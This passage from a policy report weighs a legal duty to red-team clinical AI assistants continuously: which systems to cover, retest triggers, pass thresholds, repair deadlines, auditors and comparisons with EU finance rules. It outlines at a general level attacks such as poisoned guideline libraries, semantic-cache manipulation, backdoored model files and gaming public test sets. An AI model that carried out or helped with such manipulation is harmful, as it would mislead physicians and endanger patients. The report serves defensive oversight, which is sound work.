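Supporters of a legal duty can argue that it is needed even if attacks aren't yet common, because buyers can't see the risk. A hospital can compare two AI assistants on price and published accuracy, but it usually can't tell which is easier to attack. A supplier that pays for thorough testing therefore has higher costs and gains little advantage with buyers, so competition gives suppliers a reason to test less. A legal duty would impose the same cost on all of them.

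One flaw can also reach every hospital that uses a product. Ordinary errors spread the same way, so this alone doesn't make attacks worse than errors. But it does make an attack more worthwhile to the attacker, because corrupting a supplier's shared cache can affect fifty hospitals with roughly the effort needed for one. The hospitals would also get the same wrong answer at the same time, so a physician who checked with a colleague at another hospital might hear it again.

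The evidence on physicians strengthens this argument. If physicians in the earlier example act on 20% of accidental harmful answers but 50% of manipulated ones, ordinary errors lead to 200 harmful decisions a year and each attack leads to about 31. It then takes about six attacks to match the errors, instead of 16. Errors still do more harm in this example, but by a smaller margin.

Voluntary arrangements also have limits. Mindgard says Doctronic closed its report twice without fixing the problem. Utah's agreement with Doctronic, published by the Utah Department of Commerce (2026), requires the company to update its cybersecurity framework regularly as new threats emerge. A company could formally satisfy that clause without letting anyone test the renewal system by attacking it. Suh Jun-gyo, who led the Korean experiment, told Korea JoongAng Daily that security validation should be mandatory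 for medical chatbots and remote consultation systems.

Hospitals may also be losing track of the AI they use. Bettelheim cites a survey of 250 health security and AI officials in which 72% said AI tools or agents were going into use without formal approval from the IT department. The survey was done for Imprivata, which sells digital security to hospitals, so the figure may be too high. Even if the true figure is half that, a duty that falls only on hospitals would miss many of these tools, and only the supplier could reliably test them.

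The best argument for a legal duty is probably that testing would produce evidence that is now missing. Without that evidence, the government has no good way to tell whether a low count of known attacks means that attacks are rare or that nobody is looking. This justifies requiring tests of products that many hospitals share and of systems that can act without a clinician's approval, because one failure could do a lot of damage before anyone noticed. It's a much weaker reason to require testing of a small advisory tool in one clinic, or to take money from protection against ransomware.

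### Findings that would change the balance

If independent testers with no more access than a patient could get the actual Utah system to renew a listed medicine for someone who shouldn't take it, the objection about unrealistic access would be much weaker. If thousands of varied attempts failed, that would be good evidence that strict limits on what a system can do are enough, and that regulators should require those limits before requiring constant testing.

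Researchers could also repeat the physician experiment with a weaker and more realistic attack, such as one false guideline, and with pharmacists and colleagues available as usual. A harmful decision rate close to the 2% seen with the honest model would suggest that clinician review is an effective safeguard. A rate near 49% would be alarming because even a weak attack would have been enough to cause it.

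A confirmed injury would prove that the danger is more than theoretical, but one case wouldn't show how common attacks are. An audit of hospital records would give a better estimate. If investigators checked the caches, libraries and logs of 300 randomly chosen hospitals and found no manipulation, they could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of hospitals had suffered an attack their checks could detect. If they found manipulation in ten, the estimated rate would be around 3%, and it would be hard to argue that a legal duty to test should wait until a patient dies.

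## What would a mandatory continuous testing regime contain?

A law requiring continuous testing of clinical AI would have to specify which systems it covers, which attacks testers must try and how often, what counts as a pass, and what happens after a failure. Nobody appears to have published a complete rule like this. Goh and colleagues' security checklist assigns each task to developers, hospital IT staff, governance committees or clinicians, and includes repeating attack tests as new techniques emerge. They call it conceptual and say it still needs validation in real hospitals. The EU has a far more detailed rule for finance, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), under which selected firms must let testers attack their live systems. Proposals below without a named source are this report's own suggestions, and their numbers are illustrative.

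### Which systems the rule would cover

The scope of testing should depend on what a system does, not on whether it is legally a medical device, because a rule limited to medical devices would exempt most clinical chatbots and scribes in the United States. But applying one strict standard to every system would waste money. Paragon Health Institute, a US policy institute, warns against adding compliance costs where variable AI output neither endangers patients nor makes the product less useful. Similarly, the European Commission lets authorities exempt a bank that meets the size criteria if its overall risk doesn't justify the test.

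For clinical AI, the tier could depend on whether the system can act without a clinician's prior approval and how many hospitals share it.

| Tier | Systems | Minimum testing |
|---|---|---|
| High | Can act without prior approval, or gives clinical advice in many hospitals | Automated checks after each change, a broader test every quarter and a yearly expert exercise |
| Medium | Gives clinical advice in one or a few hospitals | Automated checks after each change and a broader test every year |
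| Low | Handles billing, scheduling or other work with no direct effect on treatment | Checks on model files and ordinary software security |

A supplier could try to escape the high tier by adding an approval button that busy physicians press without reading. The regulator should therefore accept approval as a safeguard only if clinicians catch planted errors in a test. Doctronic's Utah system would enter the high tier once physicians stopped approving each renewal in advance. The hypothetical hospital assistant can't act, but it would also be in the high tier if its supplier sold it to 40 hospitals.

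### The minimum set of attacks

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends a standing set of tests that covers known jailbreaks, prompt injections, poisoned document libraries, private data extraction, tool misuse and system overload. Goh and colleagues describe an overload attack in which attackers repeatedly request an excessively detailed report on the same scan, which slows the service for everyone else. Tests for clinical systems also need to include attacks on the image search, the semantic cache and the model file.

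The law could name the parts of a system that testers must attack, and the regulator could keep a current list of attacks for each part. A supplier could then leave out the cache tests only if its product had no cache. If the law named particular attacks, it would soon be out of date, and if it required only "appropriate" testing, suppliers could choose attacks they expected their products to withstand.

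### Why a calendar alone fails

Device regulation has traditionally combined one thorough validation with periodic checks. *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* points out that this assumes a fairly stable system. But suppliers release new models, and hospitals rewrite prompts and add documents, as *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) notes. If the hospital tests its assistant every January and the supplier changes the model every month, physicians use untested versions for eleven months of the year. Quarterly tests would reduce that to eight months.

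RAPS's *Experts propose new framework for overseeing GenAI* describes a proposal by Patel and Blumenthal to oversee generative AI more the way health systems oversee clinicians, with structured evaluation, supervised use and recertification. Fixed recertification dates would work less well for software than for doctors, because a supplier can replace a model overnight.

Retesting only after changes isn't enough either, because attackers can learn new methods while the system stays the same. The US Department of Health and Human Services' proposed *HIPAA Security Rule to Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025) would require organisations to review their risk assessment at least every 12 months and after relevant changes, and to evaluate such changes before making them. A rule for clinical AI could use the same structure with more specific triggers.

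| Trigger | Why the old result may no longer hold | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier updates the model, announced or not | The new model may follow false text more often | The full set of automated attacks |
| New embedding model | Different documents and cached questions now count as similar | Planted documents and cache matches |
| Changed cache threshold | More questions may receive the wrong stored answer | Similar questions that need different answers |
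| New document source | More people can put text in front of the model | Documents planted through that source |
| Newly published attack | Attackers have a method that earlier testers didn't try | The new attack, adapted to the system |
| Incident | The earlier tests missed something | The suspected attack and variations on it |

A silent update is the hardest trigger for retesting to act on, because the hospital doesn't know it has happened. If the hospital runs the model itself, it can detect a change by comparing file hashes. If it rents the model over the internet, it could ask the same 100 questions every night and check for sudden changes in the answers, but this could miss an update that affects only how the model responds to attacks. The rule should therefore require suppliers to announce every model change in advance and attach a version number to each answer.

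US policy may be moving the other way. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) argues that hospitals need standard disclosures from suppliers to compare products and audit the models they use. It reports warnings that HTI-5, a proposed federal rule, would abolish the only national requirement for such disclosures about AI in certified electronic patient records.

Someone outside the team that runs the system should also be able to demand a retest. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* proposes that a clinical safety office, ethics committee or patient body should control at least one trigger for retesting. This would help guard against a team avoiding tests that might reveal problems.

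Triggers can also backfire if each one requires an expensive test. *Who moved my scan?* reports that the cost of reassessing medical AI almost always leads developers to avoid retraining or revalidating it after launch. A supplier might delay a security repair for the same reason. The rule should therefore let suppliers release urgent repairs after a short automated check, with the fuller test to follow within a few weeks.

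### One year with the hospital assistant

Each automated check runs overnight on an isolated copy of the assistant. It sends 300 known attacks and 300 ordinary questions, tries to pass a cached answer from one account to another, and confirms that the assistant refuses to load an altered model file. The attack set grows over time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends turning every attack a red team discovers into an automated test and requiring each new release to pass all of these tests.

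Each quarter, the team runs a broader test that adds new attacks, and clinicians grade the answers. Each year, three specialists with full access to the copy spend three weeks looking for failures.

| Month | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| January | Yearly exercise | Specialists attack the letters and question box, both search indexes, the cache and the model file |
| February | Supplier announces a new language model | Automated check, then two weeks of silent running beside the old model |
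| April | Quarterly test | New wording, planted guidelines and altered X-rays |
| May | Hospital starts copying guidelines from a medical society's website | The team plants a false guideline in a copy of the site |
| July | Quarterly test | As in April, with new attacks |
| August | Supplier replaces the embedding model | Automated check, plus full library and cache tests |
| September | Researchers publish a new cache attack | The team adapts it and tries it within 30 days |
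| October | Quarterly test | As in April, with new attacks |
| November | A physician reports an answer based on a withdrawn guideline | Investigation, repair and retest |

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* calls the silent running in February a shadow deployment. The new model answers real questions, but the hospital records its answers without showing them to physicians. This can expose ordinary errors and unexpected refusals before anyone relies on the model, but it reveals little about attacks.

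The August change may make a previously safe cache threshold unsafe, because similarity scores from different embedding models aren't comparable. Yet the change could easily look like routine maintenance. Suppose the old model gave a question about an adult dose and one about a child's dose a similarity of 0.76, and the new model gives them 0.84. With the threshold still at 0.80, the cache would start giving the adult answer to the question about the child, although nobody had changed its settings.

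The hospital can investigate the November incident only if it kept suitable logs. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* recommends recording the model version, the identity of each retrieved document, the system's tool use and any human approvals. With those records, the team can find every answer that used the withdrawn guideline and tell the physicians who read one. The survey also recommends limiting who can access the logs and how long they are kept, since they may contain patient data.

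Tests on a copy can't measure whether staff would notice a real attack. The EU's finance rule handles this by requiring covert tests on live systems, although the European Commission acknowledges that these tests could crash the systems or cause data loss. A hospital shouldn't risk giving a physician false advice in a test. It could instead upload an unauthorised guideline about an invented disease to the live library and measure how long staff take to find it.

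### What counts as a pass

The simplest rule, failing any system after a single successful attack, would not work because language models vary too much from one run to the next. It would also reward suppliers for testing less. If an attack succeeds in 0.1% of attempts, a system has a 90% chance of getting through 100 attempts without a failure, but only a 5% chance of getting through 3,000.

A fixed limit on the failure rate has a different fault, which is that it ignores how serious each failure is. Suppose the limit is 2%. A system that fails in 4% of attempts by recommending a scan a week late would be rejected, while one that fails in 1% by recommending a dangerous drug would pass. A supplier could also lower its failure rate by adding attacks that the system easily resists. Ten failures in 200 attempts is 5%, but adding 800 attempts that all fail to break the system would lower the rate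 to 1%.

The limits should therefore depend on the harm and apply separately to each type of attack. Lee and colleagues used three levels of harm, which five clinicians set by considering the likely consequences, whether they were reversible, and whether regulators warn against the treatment. Some of these judgements are debatable. For example, oxycodone counted as highly harmful for a severe cough but extremely harmful for a tension headache. A regulator that used such levels would need to publish many graded examples.

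For extreme harm, the rule could require 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of attempts succeed. Testers could show this with no successes in about 300 attempts, at most one in about 475, or at most two in about 630. With 475 attempts, a system with a true attack success rate of 0.1% would pass about 92% of the time, and one with a rate of 1% would pass only about 5% of the time. The testers must choose the number of attempts beforehand, because otherwise they could keep testing until the system passed by chance.

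A supplier whose system passes would still have to deal with the attacks that succeeded. The rule should also limit how many ordinary questions the system may refuse, so that it can't pass by answering hardly anything.

### Training to the test

A regulator can't rely only on published attacks, because developers can train a model on a fixed set. Pan and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. Their own tests may contain an example. GPT-4o was among the top models on medical exam questions but dropped considerably on open-ended health cases, while MedGemma moved up. The team interprets this as a sign that developers optimise for particular benchmarks, but it could also mean that the two tests require different skills.

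Keeping the attacks secret only partly solves the problem. When the model runs on the supplier's servers, the supplier receives the text of every attack in the test and could train on it afterwards. A workable rule would combine three sets:

- a public set, so that suppliers can find and fix basic faults cheaply
- a confidential set, from which the regulator removes any attack after using it
- new attacks written for each yearly exercise

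If public attacks succeed 1% of the time and new ones 15%, the supplier has probably tuned its system to the public set, although the new attacks may also be harder. Lee and colleagues set a precedent for keeping attack text confidential by publishing only a redacted example and letting journal editors and qualified reviewers request the rest.

### Repair deadlines

HHS's proposal would give organisations 15 days to patch a critical risk and 30 days to patch a high one. If no patch exists, that period starts only when one becomes available, and until then the organisation must reduce the risk by other means. This rule makes sense for ordinary software, but prompt injection may never have a complete patch, so the period for fixing an AI flaw might never start.

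A rule for clinical AI should therefore set separate deadlines for containing a flaw and repairing it. Containing it means stopping the attack from reaching patients, for example by switching off the cache or blocking uploads to the library. Only the 15-day and 30-day figures in the table come from HHS.

| Harm the attack could cause | Contain within | Repair and retest within |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme | 24 hours | 15 days |
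| High | 7 days | 30 days |
| Moderate | 30 days | 90 days |

If the supplier can't repair the flaw in time, the containment should stay in place until it does. The EU's finance rule is much slower. Testers have four weeks after the attacks end to write their report, and the firm's defenders have ten. The firm then has eight weeks after the authority accepts both reports to submit a repair plan, so the plan can arrive more than four months after the attacks end. That would be far too slow for a flaw that could mislead a physician tomorrow, but the plan's required contents are worth copying. For each finding, the firm must give the root cause, the planned repair and its expected completion date, the staff responsible, and the risk of doing nothing.

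### Reporting unrepaired flaws

Suppliers can reasonably object that a report on an unrepaired flaw helps attackers, but secrecy lets a supplier leave the flaw unrepaired, as Mindgard says Doctronic did. The rule could address both concerns by limiting what each group is told. The regulator would receive the full report. Every hospital that uses the product would learn within a day which function is at risk and how to contain the problem, but would not receive the attack text. The public would get a summary once the flaw was repaired, or after 90 days if it was not.

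Publishing after 90 days puts pressure on the supplier, but it is riskier for prompt injection than for ordinary flaws because the attack may still work. The public summary should describe the type of attack, the possible harm and the safeguards in place, but leave out anything that would help someone repeat it. Even this summary could give an attacker a hint, but the risk is probably worth taking because hospitals can't protect their patients from a flaw they don't know about.

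### Power to suspend use

*Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* recommends conditional approval with set review dates, after which reviewers could continue, modify, restrict, suspend or withdraw the authorisation. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* also recommends that hospitals be able to suspend a system or return to an earlier version when safety signals emerge. *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology* calls for a defined way to return to an earlier version or work without AI.

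Suspension can also harm patients if staff depend on the system, so the regulator should usually suspend only the affected function. If the X-ray search fails a test, physicians could still use the guideline answers. The hospital should also practise working without the assistant, much as it does for power cuts.

To be able to return to an earlier version, the hospital has to keep both the old embedding model and the index built with it, because the old model can't search an index built with the new one. The old version may also contain a flaw that the update repaired, so the team should run the automated check on the restored version before physicians use it.

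### What it would cost

No hospital or supplier appears to have published the price of a full attack test on a clinical AI system. The known costs cover either much less or much more than such a test. Pan and colleagues report fees of $33 to $42 for running their full set of automated tests on one model. Weekly tests would therefore cost about $2,000 a year, excluding the cost of staff to build the test copy, adapt the attacks and grade the answers.

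At the other extreme, BAUER GROUP's *RTS (EU) 2025/1190*, a company guide to the EU's finance rule, says that a test typically costs €150,000 to €500,000 and takes 9 to 14 months, but it gives no source for these figures. They are for a test that includes at least 12 weeks of attacks on a bank's live systems, which is much more than most clinical products need.

Staff time gives a rough starting estimate of what testing the hospital assistant would cost. Suppose 20 automated checks take four hours each to set up and review, three quarterly tests take 40 hours each, and the yearly exercise takes 360 hours. HHS puts an information security analyst's time at $119.94 an hour, including benefits and overheads, so the total of 560 hours would cost about $67,000 a year. Outside specialists would probably charge more, and clinicians' time would be extra.

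Shared testing would reduce the cost to each hospital. If the supplier tested the common parts once for all 40 hospitals, each hospital's share would be about $1,700. Each would still have to test its own document library, cache settings and user accounts, which would add about $9,600 for 80 hours a year. The EU's finance rule already allows firms that use the same supplier to pool their tests, and at least one attack scenario must then include the supplier's systems.

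These sums are small for a large company but could pay for much of a salary at a start-up. Exempting small companies would still be a mistake, because a start-up's software can renew prescriptions for as many patients as a large company's. The regulator could help small companies more by supplying free attack sets and test tools.

Hospitals would also need help, because many would have to build a testing programme from almost nothing. In a national US sample, only 58.1% of hospitals monitored their AI after introducing it in 2024, according to *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*.

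The reaction to HHS's data-security proposal shows how strongly hospitals may resist. Officials expected the whole package, which included penetration tests, to cost about $9 billion in the first year and $6 billion a year afterwards (BenefitsPRO, 2025). The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) said that these estimates could be significantly too low, which is plausible because HHS allowed an average of only two hours for a yearly compliance audit. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027*, the proposal drew nearly 5,000 comments, and more than 100 health systems and other provider organisations joined a call to withdraw it. HHS has postponed the rule to July 2027. A duty that began with the high tier would affect far fewer organisations and might meet less opposition.

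False alarms also take staff time. Twenty automated checks a year, with 600 replies each, produce 12,000 replies. If an automated judge wrongly flags 7% of the harmless ones, people have to read about 840 false alarms a year, or 16 a week. At two minutes each, that would take about 28 hours a year. These alarms come from the copy, so they go to the test team and don't interrupt physicians. The team could become careless, so someone should occasionally add a known harmful reply to the flagged ones and check that the reviewers catch it.

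Some duties could end when they are no longer useful. HealthExec's *Healthcare AI regulation needs nuance, balance* reports Kev Coleman's argument that a duty aimed at a known fault should stop applying to a system once the fault is fixed, because otherwise companies have little incentive to improve. Ending the duty works for a flaw that can be fully repaired, such as vLLM's incomplete image keys, where one inexpensive automated check could replace further expert testing, but not for prompt injection, because attackers can adapt to a repair. A supplier with two clean yearly exercises could still earn fewer quarterly tests, as long as every change still triggered the automated check.

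*Clinical AI Beyond Development* finds that direct evidence on monitoring clinical AI in live use is still limited, so nobody can say with confidence how much harm a testing rule would prevent. Lawmakers could therefore let the whole rule expire after five years unless the regulator showed that the tests had found serious flaws that cheaper checks missed.

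## Who should run the tests, and who should audit them?

No single organisation can test the whole hospital assistant, because several organisations control parts of it. The hospital manages the guideline library, the cache settings and the staff accounts. The manufacturer writes the software, chooses the search model and may rent the language model from a third company that keeps the parameters secret.

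### Five possible testers

The table compares the candidates. A notified body is an organisation, often a private company, that EU governments authorise to assess medical devices.

| Candidate | Access | Skill | Independence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | The software and search model, but not a rented model's parameters | Knows the product best | Low, because a bad result can delay sales | Low per hospital, since all customers share it |
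| Hospital | Its own library, cache, X-ray index and accounts | Has clinicians but few AI attackers | Moderate, because it may have to expose its own mistakes | High for a small hospital |
| Specialist laboratory | Whatever the contract allows | Strong on attacks, but may have to hire clinicians | Moderate, because the client chooses and pays it | High per test |
| Regulator or notified body | Documents, and a working copy if the law lets it demand one | Strong on rules, usually weaker on attacks | High for a regulator, lower for a notified body that the manufacturer pays | Public money or fees |
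| Outside researchers | Public chatbots and openly available models | Uneven, sometimes excellent | High, though some sell security services | Low for the manufacturer |

The manufacturer is the obvious choice to run routine checks, because it can run them before each release. But it has a reason to choose mild attacks, and it can't see what each hospital has put in its library.

A hospital can plant a false guideline in a copy of its library and see whether the model's answer changes, but it can't inspect a rented model for a backdoor. Further training can't be relied on to remove one. Goh and colleagues cite research from the AI company Anthropic in which backdoors survived the usual safety training. They want suppliers to document where the training data came from, the hospital's IT security team to verify the model's origin and backdoor tests, and a clinical governance committee to oversee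 the evaluation of its medical reasoning. This division of work is sensible, but with a rented model the IT team can check little more than the supplier's paperwork.

The company that owns the rented model also has to cooperate. If its terms of use forbid hostile prompts, it could close the manufacturer's account during a test. The contract should therefore give testers written permission to attack the model.

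A specialist laboratory can bring experience from many products. For attacks on the model itself, it could use MedAIScout, a semi-automated tool from Dharmalingam and Mitra that looks up published machine-learning vulnerabilities relevant to a device. They tried it on five FDA-approved devices. The tool could give a laboratory a useful starting list, but it can't find unpublished flaws.

The regulator could hire its own attackers, but it would need a lot of them, and if a product it had tested harmed someone, it would have a reason to defend its earlier verdict. Outside researchers don't have that conflict of interest, but they usually can't reach the parts of a product that matter most. Mindgard, for example, could test Doctronic's public chatbot but not the system that renews prescriptions in Utah.

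Dividing the work among these candidates leaves interactions between the parts untested. Suppose the manufacturer tests the cache with its own sample questions, and the hospital tests its library with the cache off. Both tests could pass, and neither would reveal that a false answer stays in the cache after the hospital deletes the guideline it came from.

In a workable arrangement, the manufacturer would test each release, the hospital would test its own data and settings, and a specialist laboratory would attack the complete assistant once a year with help from both. Researchers could report flaws at any time. The regulator would set the rules and oversee the auditors.

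### Keeping the auditor separate from the tester

A tester attacks the system, while an auditor checks whether the testing was competent and independent and whether anyone acted on the results. If one firm did both, it would be judging its own work.

An auditor who looks only at documents can miss a serious fault. In 2010, French inspectors found that the company Poly Implant Prothèse had filled breast implants with industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had audited the company's quality system for years but announced its visits in advance. EU device law now requires notified bodies to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years.

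Payment can also compromise an auditor. If a manufacturer chooses and pays its auditor, it can replace a strict one with a lenient one the next year. Economists led by Esther Duflo tested an alternative with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. They assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and the factories polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't establish that random assignment alone would work. A medical regulator could copy all of these changes by collecting a fee from every supplier and assigning the auditors itself.

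### What an auditor checks

Financial regulators already ask for much of the evidence an auditor would need. *DORA*, a page from Austria's financial regulator (FMA), lists test plans, a defined scope, rules for penetration tests, detailed reports with the severity of each finding, and proof that the firm has fixed the vulnerabilities. An auditor of clinical AI should also examine the AI's raw replies and repeat some of the attacks.

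| What the auditor checks | How | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Compare the tested parts and attackers with the threat model | The threat model includes an employee who uploads guidelines, but the team tested only typed questions |
| Raw logs | Read a random sample of complete replies, including those graded harmless | The grades don't match the replies |
| Attack results | Re-run a random sample on the isolated copy, with the same settings | The success rate is much higher than the tester reported |
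| Qualifications | Check the testers' earlier work and who graded medical harm | Nobody on the team has attacked a search index |
| Conflicts of interest | Examine contracts, shareholdings and recent jobs | The testers also built the filter they tested |
| Repair | Repeat the successful attacks, with variations, on the version now in use | The supplier closed the report without a retest |

The auditor's samples needn't be large. If the tester has wrongly graded 5% of the replies, an auditor who reads 60 of them at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one error (1 − 0.95⁶⁰).

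When an auditor re-runs attacks, a change in the success rate can be much stronger evidence than a single changed reply. Suppose the tester reported that 2% of attacks succeeded, but when the auditor repeats 200 of them, 14 succeed, or 7%. If the true rate were still 2%, a result that high would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 audits. The auditor should then check whether the model or its settings have changed before accusing anyone of dishonesty.

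Sampling also keeps the cost down. If an audit took 60 hours, it would cost about $7,200 at the rate HHS uses for a security analyst, roughly a tenth of the earlier estimate for a year's tests. It would cost more if clinicians had to regrade many replies.

### How finance divides the work

EU financial law already separates these roles. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires all but the smallest financial firms to test the systems behind their critical or important functions at least once a year. The testers may be employees or outsiders, but they must be independent.

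Selected firms must also undergo threat-led penetration testing, in which testers imitate the attackers most likely to target each firm. The European Commission's detailed rules follow TIBER-EU, an earlier framework from the European Central Bank.

The firm first appoints a small control team, which manages the exercise and hides it from the staff who defend the firm's systems. An outside provider of threat intelligence typically spends about four weeks studying who might attack the firm and how. The testers then try to reach agreed targets in the live systems. Afterwards, they replay the attack with the defenders so both sides can learn from it.

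If the testers get stuck, the control team may give them what the rules call a leg-up, such as access to an internal network. Red-team tests of clinical AI could allow the same help. If the testers fail to get a false guideline into the library, the hospital could put it there for them so that they can still measure how often the assistant repeats it. The report would have to state that the testers had help, because otherwise readers would overestimate what an outsider could do.

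| Question | Rule for threat-led tests |
|---|---|
| Who is tested? | Mainly the largest banks, payment firms, insurers and trading venues, and the central institutions that settle trades |
| How often? | At least every three years, unless the authority changes the interval |
| When are outside testers compulsory? | Always for banks that count as significant under EU supervision; for other firms, at least every third test |
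| What does the authority attest? | That the firm carried out the test according to the rules |

The requirement for outside testers still lets a firm that isn't a significant bank use its own staff for two tests out of three, so on a three-year cycle an outside team might test it only once every nine years. But the firm needs the authority's approval to use internal testers, and it must always get its threat intelligence from outside. The Commission also counts a mixed team as internal, so a firm can't satisfy the requirement by adding one outsider to its own team.

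The rules require an outside team to have a manager with at least five years of experience in penetration testing and red-teaming, and at least two more testers with two years each. The testers must also supply five references and carry insurance against misconduct and negligence.

The authority's own test managers follow every phase. The Commission encourages authorities not to let these managers supervise the same firm during the test. This separation is worth copying, because a hospital might hide fewer problems from a test manager who isn't also inspecting it.

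The attestation lets authorities in other EU countries accept the same test. It confirms that the firm tested properly, not that the firm is secure. A medical regulator would need to make the same distinction clear, since patients and physicians could easily take "tested" to mean "safe".

### Where hospitals differ from banks

The biggest difference from banking is that hospitals can't safely copy DORA's attacks on live systems. The harm from a delayed cancer diagnosis can't be reversed the way a false payment often can.

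A bank's testers want to know whether an attacker can reach a target, so one successful route is enough. But testers of a language model also have to measure how often an attack works.

Finding qualified testers would be difficult too. Few laboratories are likely to have five references from attacks on clinical AI, because the field is new. The EU's finance rules allow exceptions when a firm can't find testers who meet every requirement, provided it deals with the added risk. In medicine, most tests might need that exception for years. A regulator could instead accept a team that combines experienced AI attackers with clinicians, even if neither group meets the whole standard alone.

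Hospitals have less money and expertise than the firms that undergo these tests. A payment firm, for example, qualifies for them automatically only if it handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years. This gap in money and expertise is another reason to put most of the duty on suppliers that serve many hospitals.

Financial authorities can also put pressure on those suppliers more easily. DORA brings critical technology suppliers under EU oversight, and as a last resort, authorities can order financial firms to suspend a supplier's service until the supplier addresses the risks they identified. Suppliers that don't have to commission these tests may still have to participate in them, as the technology company BAUER GROUP notes about itself. In American medicine, the FDA regulates the device manufacturer and another part of HHS enforces the hospital's data security, but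 the owner of the language model may not be overseen by either agency.

There is also little evidence yet on how well the DORA version works. According to BAUER GROUP, systemically important firms have until 17 January 2028 to complete their first test.

### Audit laws for AI developers

American lawmakers have begun to regulate audits of AI companies, but so far they have focused mostly on catastrophes. In July 2026, Illinois enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which DLA Piper (2026) described that month as the only US AI law that requires a third-party audit.

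The Act's audit duty starts on 1 January 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the duty covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Each year, an independent auditor must check whether the developer has followed the Act's requirements for managing catastrophic risks. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

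The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) gives auditors access to all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted documents, but the developer may require auditors to read this material on its premises and may restrict their notes. The Senate adopted the amendment on 21 May together with three others, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, so the final text may differ slightly. Such secrecy rules are reasonable for model parameters, but an auditor of clinical AI would still need to take away enough evidence to defend a finding.

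SB 315 doesn't cover the hospital assistant. The developer of the language model inside it might have to undergo the audit, but the auditor would look at how the company manages catastrophic risks. The Act defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A false guideline that seriously harmed 60 patients would probably not count, because the model must also have helped create a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded human control.

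California's AB 1405 is more relevant to medical AI because it isn't limited to the largest models. It regulates auditors but doesn't require anyone to hire one (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From 1 January 2029, only auditors on a state register may carry out a "covered AI audit", which the law defines as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. An audit of a hospital chatbot could therefore be covered if it checked compliance with a California law, but not if it checked only FDA requirements.

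The law's rules on independence would be a good starting point for medical AI. Auditors can't evaluate anything they materially designed, built or operated for the client. They also can't assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the client in a job with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. The report must describe any important gaps in the auditor's access, so a supplier couldn't withhold the model file and then advertise a clean audit. Auditors must keep their evidence for at least ten years.

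An earlier version of the law barred auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after the audit. The version that passed only bars the people conducting the audit from seeking or accepting such a job while they are working on it, so an auditor who hopes for one later still has a reason to be lenient.

Registration is also much weaker than accreditation. Auditors give the state a list of their qualifications, a description of their services and their standard procedure, but they don't have to pass an examination. The state must announce that registration isn't an endorsement. Licensed accountants can meet the law's independence rules by following their profession's standards, which contain little about how to attack a semantic cache. A medical regulator could instead give candidates a test report with planted faults and accredit those who find them.

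California enacted a companion law, SB 813, at the same time. It sets out how third-party organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law, according to CIO Dive. A bipartisan federal discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would have the government license the organisations that audit large AI developers, according to DLA Piper. Virginia has told officials to study a similar scheme.

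The White House has so far chosen a voluntary approach. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump that provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The Associated Press reported that the companies would police themselves, and nobody can enforce the accord in court. The accord covers the companies' own controls, so it gives a hospital no right to an audit of a medical product built on one of their models.

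### What hospital accreditation adds

The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, could influence them without a new law. In September 2025, it and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, published guidance on the responsible use of AI. The guidance recommends that hospitals set up formal oversight of AI, protect patient data, assess risks and bias, monitor quality after launch, train staff, tell patients about AI where appropriate and report safety problems confidentially.

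On security, the guidance recommends encryption, access controls, regular security assessments and a plan for responding to incidents. These measures would help protect the assistant's library and accounts. But the guidance is voluntary and doesn't set out a programme of attacks on the AI itself. A hospital could follow it by running an ordinary security assessment, without ever planting a false guideline or testing the cache.

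The Joint Commission could improve on this without running such tests itself. Its surveyors already check whether hospitals practise for emergencies, and they could also ask for the latest attack test, the auditor's report and proof that any flaws found were fixed. Even surveyors who can't judge an attack's success rate could see whether the hospital had tested its own library or only filed the supplier's certificate.

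### Reporting flaws from outside

People without a testing contract may also find flaws, as Mindgard did. In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the supplier privately, allows time for a repair and then publishes. Section 524B already requires makers of cyber devices to have a procedure for this, but the supplier of a chatbot outside device law may have only a customer support address. A testing law should require every supplier to name a security contact and have a person, not an automated system, decide when to close a report.

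One flaw may affect many products. The researchers who found weak cache keys in vLLM also found flaws in four other programs, each with its own developers. If the flaw is in a rented language model, the researcher may not know which medical products use the model. A coordinator, such as the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, can help find the affected suppliers and agree on a date to publish the flaw.

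Researchers also take a legal risk. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. This policy doesn't bind state prosecutors, and it doesn't stop a company from suing the researcher or closing their account. Firm legal protection would probably lead to more reports, but it should require researchers to use their own accounts and invented patients, stop as soon as they see real patient data, and never attack a system while it is advising on someone's care.

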